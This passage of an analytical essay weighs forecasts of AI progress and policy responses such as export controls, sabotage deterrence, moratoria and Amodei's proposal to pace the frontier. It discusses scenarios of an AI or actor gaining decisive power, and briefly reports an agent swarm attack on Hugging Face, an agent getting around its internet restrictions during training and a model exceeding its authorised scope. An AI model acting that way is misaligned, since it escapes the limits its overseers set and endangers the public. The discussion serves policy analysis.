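| 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The date therefore moves by more than two years depending on how much AI helps programmers today, which nobody has measured well. The team also extrapolated from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

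Forecasters can also use judgement to adjust a model's output for whatever the model leaves out. Halstead thought his model's 70% for an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. He had once moved that date to 2030, and in August he thought 2030 looked better. Three months later, he expected a still more capable AI in 2027. Allowing for unknown factors usually makes a date later, although they can also speed up progress.

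### Who has been right so far

Kokotajlo's best-known success is a scenario he published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, describing AI up to 2026. Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, lists some of the scenario's errors in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that hadn't happened. In November 2026, Williams still thought the scenario had held up surprisingly well. The scenario deserves credit, but people tend to remember successful predictions and forget the rest.

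The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 were much too cautious. That miss alone wouldn't prove much, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% probability should happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

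The leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that marks prominent predictions as hits or misses. By September it had graded five, and the olympiad medal prediction was the only hit. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The sample is tiny and comes from the most prominent predictions, which are probably less reliable than most.

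The two assessments differ partly because a hit-or-miss score treats a forecast that comes true a month late like one that never comes true. For example, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and the Ledger counts this as a miss. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding product said AI wrote nearly all of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Anthropic later put the share at about 80%. Amodei's prediction was therefore roughly right for Anthropic, though slightly early, but that doesn't show he was right about other companies.

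Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, has also graded *AI 2027*. In February 2026, it estimated that AI was progressing at about two-thirds of the story's pace, and in August it put the figure at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it used. The team thought the story was about right on how far China's best models lag behind. The prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026 was wrong, and the story's largest error was predicting that the public would pay more attention to AI. The team also conceded that the story had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, which made later progress look slower by comparison.

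A single percentage for the story's pace obscures a large difference between measures. If METR is right, AI's effect on research is about five months ahead of the story's schedule, but the length of real-world tasks AI can complete is behind, and Naam finds that this gap is growing.

So far, people who expected fast progress have done better at predicting what AI can do, but they have often been too early about when people would use it. Their forecasts for automated coding therefore deserve more trust than their forecasts for the economy. Their record may still worsen. Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Greenblatt gave that only about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. But Greenblatt has also been too cautious. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

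Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. A clear AI lead over people working without AI would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but a tie doesn't refute it.

### A chain for the Decisive scenario

None of the forecasts in the first table gives the probability of the Decisive scenario, because superintelligence could exist without giving anyone enough power to override everyone else. A forecaster could instead estimate the probability that one actor or AI system has both superintelligence and that much power by the end of 2035, assuming no government or group of companies deliberately slows AI down for more than a year. This outcome requires the first four of the five links in the dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*.

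The table gives two invented sets of estimates, one from a doubter and one from someone who finds the scenario plausible.

| Link, if the earlier ones hold | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the research at a leading developer | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Progress then accelerates to superintelligence | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The leader stays well ahead of its rivals | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The lead becomes power over everyone else | 0.4 | 0.6 |
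| All four hold | about 5% | about 20% |

The believer is only moderately more confident about each link, but the resulting probability is four times as high. Both consider the Decisive scenario less likely than not, but still far too probable to ignore.

The chain also shows how much a piece of news should change an estimate. If AI takes over nearly all the research at a leading company, the first link becomes certain, which raises the doubter's estimate from about 5% to 8% and the believer's from 20% to 25%. If rivals then match each new model within weeks, the doubter might lower the third link from 0.5 to 0.2, which would bring their estimate down to about 3%.

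An earlier date for a milestone doesn't necessarily make the scenario more likely. Someone who now expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 instead of 2030 has more reason to hurry, but both dates are well before 2035, so the probability of the first link might barely change. The probabilities of the later links would change only if the new date affects them, for example by giving governments less time to prepare.

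### Mistakes that chains invite

The most serious mistake is to estimate each link separately and then multiply, as if the links were independent. Suppose there are four links and an even chance that AI research is easy to automate and speed up. If it is, each link has a 90% chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has a 30% chance. Each link therefore has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying the four averages gives 13%. The true probability that all four hold is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.3⁴, or 33%.

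To avoid this, a forecaster has to estimate each link as if the earlier ones had already held. If AI has already automated research and progress has accelerated to superintelligence, the sceptics were probably wrong about bottlenecks, and some of their other doubts may be wrong too. An earlier link can also make a later one less likely. For example, a visible intelligence explosion would give rivals a strong reason to steal the leader's model, making it harder for the leader to stay ahead.

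The statistician Nate Silver's *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015) shows how a chain of probabilities can mislead. Silver divided Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each one, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives three stages has probably shown strengths that will help in the fourth, so the later probabilities should have been higher.

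Splitting an event into more stages also tends to lower its estimated probability, because people hesitate to give any stage a 98% chance. Ten stages at 80% each give the whole event an 11% chance. One way to check for this is to estimate the whole event directly as well and, if the two answers are far apart, work out why.

Detailed stories cause the opposite problem, because each added detail can make a story more vivid but less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, and that the team tried to make its scenario as plausible as such a detailed story could be. If a story contained 30 independent details, each with a 90% chance of coming true, the chance of all 30 coming true would be about 4%. *AI 2027* was therefore unlikely to come true exactly as written, so errors in its details are only weak evidence against its main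 mechanism.

A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Even if the leader never gets far ahead, its AI could strike a bargain with a rival's AI, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Or a small group could use AI to seize power in the leading country and gain superiority over other countries more slowly. If the main route has a 5% chance, and the others together have a 4% chance when the main one fails, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or about 9%, nearly double the doubter's answer without those routes.

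AI estimates of the links after the first may be less reliable, because each of those links is a conditional question and AI has been weaker at those. Astral Codex Ten's article on AI forecasting reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts thought it had since improved but was still worse than the best superforecasters.

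Even a correct conditional probability may not show what causes what. For example, developers might be more likely to pause after a frightening accident. Disaster could then be more common in futures with a pause than in those without one, even if every pause made disaster less likely. Someone deciding whether to pause would need to estimate how the same situation would turn out with and without a pause.

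## Choosing policies when the scenario is uncertain

The value of most AI policies, including a pause, depends partly on which scenario is unfolding. Governments have to choose before anyone knows the scenario, but they can still work out how much harm each policy would do if they guessed wrong.

### Eight possible worlds

Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs article, offers a way to choose policies when the scenario is uncertain. Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, wrote the article with Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will its progress stay uneven and limited for a long time? Can rivals easily copy breakthroughs? Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to imitate others and sell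 cheaply? Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

| World | AI | Catching up | China | Suggested US policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, enforce the tightest possible export controls, guard models against theft |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down when safety requires it, share access with allies selectively |
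| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defences against AI-enabled attacks, stay at the frontier, work with China to keep AI from rogue actors |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | Limited | Hard | Racing | Fund research and manufacturing for the long term, get AI into wide use early |
| 6 | Limited | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on spreading the gains |
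| 7 | Limited | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad fast, perhaps by publishing safe versions |
| 8 | Limited | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default choice |

The first two questions roughly match the two-by-two table of capability and ownership. The Decisive scenario could happen in worlds 1 and 2, and worlds 7 and 8 resemble the Distributed one. The match is only rough because Sullivan and Feldman count countries, so their table doesn't distinguish a world in which one American company leads from one in which five share the lead.

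Some policies make sense in one world but not in another. In world 1, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as the government can enforce them. In world 7, they think the controls would achieve less and might even hurt the United States, because China could quickly replicate whatever it couldn't buy. Publishing a model's weights helps win foreign users in world 7, but in world 1 it would give away the lead that the whole strategy depends on.

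They advise picking the most likely world, choosing policies that suit it, and then checking how those policies would perform in the most dangerous worlds. They prefer policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. They also want a plan ready for every world, and they want intelligence agencies to watch for signs of a shift from one world to another.

The three answers aren't independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities can give the wrong probability for a world. Suppose someone puts the chance of superintelligence at 40%, the chance that catching up is hard at 50%, and the chance that China is racing at 50%. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of world 1, which combines all three. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. If superintelligence makes a racing China 90% likely,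 the chance of world 1 rises to 18%.

The framework takes American advantage over China as the goal, so it is less useful to a country that fears dependence on both. It also has no question about whether people can control superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding one if superintelligence comes within reach, but by then a government following the plan for world 1 might already have started its Manhattan Project.

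### Wide access and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from AI, rather than restrict who can have the technology. They argue that defences against misuse mostly belong outside the model. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few companies because such limits are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and because those companies would be single points of failure and hold too much power.

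This fits worlds 7 and 8 well. It relies on harm being limited enough to recover from and slow enough to learn from. A bank that loses money to AI-assisted fraud can repay its customers and improve its checks, but nobody can repair the damage after an AI has taken control of a country.

Defenders have little time to prepare even for smaller harms. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, so defenders have roughly that long between the first model with a dangerous skill and the day anyone can download one. That is too short for a hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers.

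### Racing for a lead

The best argument for racing is that the leader has time to be careful. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to make superintelligence safe. A country seven months ahead could stop for five months to do alignment research and still be in front. It could then press other countries to accept an international safety regime.

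Rendall and colleagues reply that this requires a great deal to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. Its government would also have to care about alignment, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in it. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power at home. The objection about alignment is the most damaging, because a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it, and a government that thinks second place means subjugation will be reluctant to do that.

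They also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a race to superintelligence came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. If he is right, an American sprint could turn world 2 into world 1. But Sullivan and Feldman warn that China could be racing in secret.

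### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any rival project that comes close. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as striking data centres. If both sides believed the threat, neither would gain much by racing.

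The policy works only if each side can see how far the other has got, has a way to stop it, and would act. There are doubts about all three, but judging when to act may be hardest. An AI project can become dangerous gradually, inside a building, without a visible event like a missile launch. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that measurements of its capability are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same project and disagree about the balance of power. Suppose a state reviews its rival's progress every three months, and each review has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

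Sabotage also requires a concentrated target, so it could stop a project that depends on a few enormous data centres but would be nearly useless against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### A moratorium

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Critics object that each country would have a reason to cheat on a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* tests that objection using a game between two countries.

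Each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

Take two equally capable states with W = 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. If one state races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82% under the model's default settings. Racing is then worth

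0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so neither state gains by breaking a joint pause if losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The same reasoning gives a second threshold, above which a state would pause even if its rival raced. The table applies the model's formulas to equal rivals.

| Assumptions | C at which each pauses if the other does | C at which each pauses whatever the other does |
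|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but racing improves a state's chances less | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Both states race below the first threshold and pause above the second. Between the two thresholds, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Inspections and open communication could help, since each state wants to pause if it is confident that the other will.

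A pause is harder to maintain between unequal rivals. Suppose the leader has a 95% chance of winning if both race or both pause. The leader does best to pause even if the follower races. But the follower can raise its own chance from 5% to 19% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless C is above about 3.9. So a country with a big lead shouldn't assume that others will join a pause because it is willing to pause itself.

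The model shows that a race isn't inevitable, but its "pause" is more attractive than a real ban. A state that pauses can still win and then get superintelligence with no risk, which is closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to a moratorium. The 15% risk is a judgement that draws on surveys, and two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute. The researchers' evidence that governments are becoming more worried is dated, because it relies heavily on measures from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked.

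The model leaves out the strongest practical objection, which is that a ban would be hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the monitoring it requires. They also expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If the computing power needed were to halve every year, a project that requires 100,000 chips today would require about 100 in ten years, and inspectors would find those much harder to detect. A moratorium would therefore have to restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs, or keep lowering its limit on computing power.

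### Slowing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed slowing AI development without halting it. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

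His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, as some supervisors do at banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He doesn't want China to overtake the United States in the meantime, so he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against model theft, The Indian Express reports.

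By November, Amodei had turned the plan into five principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. That is a good question, because a treaty could make a pause feasible but could not answer the objection that it is undesirable.

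Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Karpf thinks competition among a handful of unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. This is a strong objection to voluntary agreements but a weaker one to the November principles, in which Amodei asks for legislation, opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and says that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability.

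Noah Smith objects for a different reason, arguing on Noahpinion that halving the pace of progress would only delay an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He thinks only a complete halt could prevent one, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange that. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins.

Smith and Amodei largely agree on how much time a slowdown would add. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two and thinks it could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a dangerous model is two years away, and researchers need three years to learn how to make it safe. Halving the pace of AI development gives them four years, which is enough if their work continues at its old speed. But if they have to study later models to learn what they need, their work slows down too, and they gain much less. Amodei thinks current models already give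 researchers plenty to study, and that this wasn't true in 2023. The value of a few extra years therefore depends on how much of what researchers learn about today's models will apply to much stronger ones.

Smith's objection is also stronger against slowing the approach to an explosion than against slowing the explosion itself. A limit on how much research AI may do would break the feedback loop even after AI could do all the research. Amodei's proposed speed limits are meant to do this, but they would have to cover every developer able to start the loop, including new ones as the number grew.

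### Why spreading AI and stopping it conflict

The policies conflict over that number. Spreading AI widely protects people against whoever might otherwise control it, but it also gives more people the means to misuse it and makes a coordinated halt harder.

If five developers could build the next dangerous model, and each had an independent 95% chance of obeying a halt, the chance that all five would obey would be 77%. With 50 such developers, it would be 8%. Someone who wants to keep a halt possible therefore has a reason to keep the number of developers small. But if a halt leaves five companies holding the only powerful models, the public has to trust those five, and they may use the models for their own benefit.

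Some forms of slowdown concentrate AI capabilities further. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would also widen the gap in capabilities between the companies and everyone else, including the governments meant to supervise those companies.

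The conflict is milder if governments set separate rules for access, weights, computing power and the right to decide. For example, a law could require an outside body's consent before a developer lets its strongest model run its own research. It could also let companies publish older models once defenders have had time to prepare. Somebody would still control the strongest models, so courts and legislators would need to be able to overrule whoever controls them.

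### Comparing losses and regrets

A table of losses makes the source of a policy disagreement easier to see. The losses below are invented and run from 0, the best possible outcome, to 100, the worst. Each column describes a way AI could develop if nobody intervened.

| Policy | Loss if Distributed | Loss if Decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Spread AI widely | 5 | 100 |
| Slow the frontier, with outside checks | 15 | 60 |
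| Moratorium | 40 | 45 |

In this example, spreading AI causes a small loss (5) if AI stays limited and a disastrous one (100) in the Decisive scenario, where one actor could gain power over everyone. A moratorium forgoes many benefits in either scenario and might fail. A policy's expected loss is the sum of its loss in each scenario times that scenario's probability. If the Decisive scenario has a 20% chance, the expected loss from spreading AI is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100, or 24.

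| Chance of the Decisive scenario | Spread widely | Slow the frontier | Moratorium | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 17 | 40 | Spread widely |
| 20% | 24 | 24 | 41 | Tie between spreading and slowing |
| 50% | 53 | 38 | 43 | Slow the frontier |
| 80% | 81 | 51 | 44 | Moratorium |

With these losses, spreading AI is best if the probability of the Decisive scenario is below 20%, slowing is best between 20% and about 63%, and a moratorium is best above that. The invented doubter who put the probability at 5% would spread AI widely, while the believer at 20% would be indifferent between spreading it and slowing down. Two people can therefore agree about the harm each policy would do and still recommend different policies.

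People who don't trust any probability assigned to the scenarios can compare the regret of each policy in each scenario. Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for that scenario.

| Policy | Regret if Distributed | Regret if Decisive | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread AI widely | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Slow the frontier, with outside checks | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Moratorium | 35 | 0 | 35 |

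Slowing the frontier has the smallest worst-case regret. But choosing a policy by its worst-case regret ignores probability, so this method would recommend slowing down even if the Decisive scenario had a one-in-a-million chance. The method is reasonable when the probability could plausibly be 5% or 50%, but misleading when there is good evidence that one scenario is very unlikely.

The table also leaves out the case where many actors have strong AI. In that case, spreading AI could do great harm through biological weapons or cyberattacks, so someone who considers this case likely should give that policy a loss well above 5 in the first column.

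Racing is not in the table because its loss depends on whose interests are counted. Suppose a government puts its loss at 10 if its own side wins and keeps control, and at 100 otherwise. Racing then beats slowing in the Decisive column only if the chance of both winning and keeping control is above 44%. With a 50% chance of winning and a 70% chance of keeping control afterwards, the chance of both is only 35%, so slowing is better. A citizen of a third country might put the loss near 100 whichever superpower won.

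### Measures that help in either scenario

Some measures are worth taking however likely each scenario is. A measure that loses 1 point in both scenarios but cuts the Decisive loss by 10 points is worthwhile only if the Decisive scenario is more than 10% likely. If it also prevents 2 points of harm in the Distributed scenario, it is worthwhile at any probability.

Outside evaluators are useful in either scenario. If AI stays limited, they can catch a company that exaggerates its safety testing. If AI starts to accelerate its own development, they may be the only outsiders who know, since the first signs would appear in unreleased models. The two camps already agree on much of this. In their joint article, Lifland and colleagues supported transparency, auditing and reporting, and said that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

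But evaluators need to be able to act on what they find. thezvi worries that companies could satisfy a requirement to write risk reports without revealing much, and that tests achieve little if nothing happens when a model fails. He points out that Anthropic has one safety framework to comply with California's law and a separate policy of its own. Companies would find it much harder to ignore an evaluator who could delay a training run or report directly to a regulator with that power.

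Incident reporting also helps in both scenarios. If a company's agents break out of a test, its competitors need to know before they run a similar one. In the Distributed scenario, reports of small failures are useful because the same fault may exist in thousands of products. In the Decisive scenario, they are useful because there may be few warnings before a large failure. The reports should include near misses, which companies have the most reason to keep quiet about.

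Better cyber defence limits ordinary crime and makes it harder to turn a lead in AI into power. Installing security fixes quickly is especially valuable because GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes into working attacks before users had installed them. Automatic updates would therefore protect people even from models that anyone can download. It is less clear that protecting model weights is useful in both scenarios, because it keeps dangerous models away from criminals and rival states but also preserves the leader's advantage.

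### Deciding in advance when to tighten the rules

Stricter measures are easier to justify if governments agree beforehand on what will trigger them. A company that has just made a breakthrough will have strong reasons to argue that the old threshold was too cautious. The table lists a possible response to evidence about each of the first four links between AI research and dominance.

| Trigger | Response |
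|---|---|
| Removing all human researchers would slow a leading developer's research by less than half | Limit how much research AI may do without human approval |
| Overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Require an independent audit before the next large training run |
| The gap in capability to the closest rival widens for two generations in a row | Give a public body access to the leader's unreleased models and restrict their private use |
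| A model takes over a realistic, defended network despite defenders with slightly older AI | Limit access to the model, repair critical systems first, and forbid publication of its weights |

The second trigger borrows the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, but a regulator would have to check it independently. Triggers should also be set below the point of danger, because AI can keep improving while an assessment is under way. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by more than 60% in that time.

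The rules should loosen as well as tighten. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company for two years and progress stayed steady, a limit meant to prevent an intelligence explosion would be hard to defend. Giving the limit an expiry date would force legislators to look at the evidence again, though companies might just wait for it to lapse.

### What governments and companies had adopted by December 2026

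Binding law covered little of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. But in July the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these three laws limits how fast AI may improve or how much research it may do. In November, Amodei was still outlining what a US federal law might contain.

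The main American agreement is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's report on the signing (September 2026) says the accord is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it morally binding. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds.

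A deal to slow down AI looked distant. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to keep an American monopoly. Amodei's support for chip controls gives China some reason to read it that way. It also makes his third step harder, since he is asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back.

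Companies have done more on evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. thezvi calls the commitment excellent but thinks the companies aren't giving the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

They have also paused some work, usually after something went wrong:

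- **OpenAI, August.** After the Hugging Face attack, it paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes.
- **Anthropic, August.** It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).
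- **OpenAI, September.** After an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press and Press Trust of India reported that month. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

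These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again. Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A voluntary promise to pause is least reliable in a close race, when a company would lose the most by pausing.
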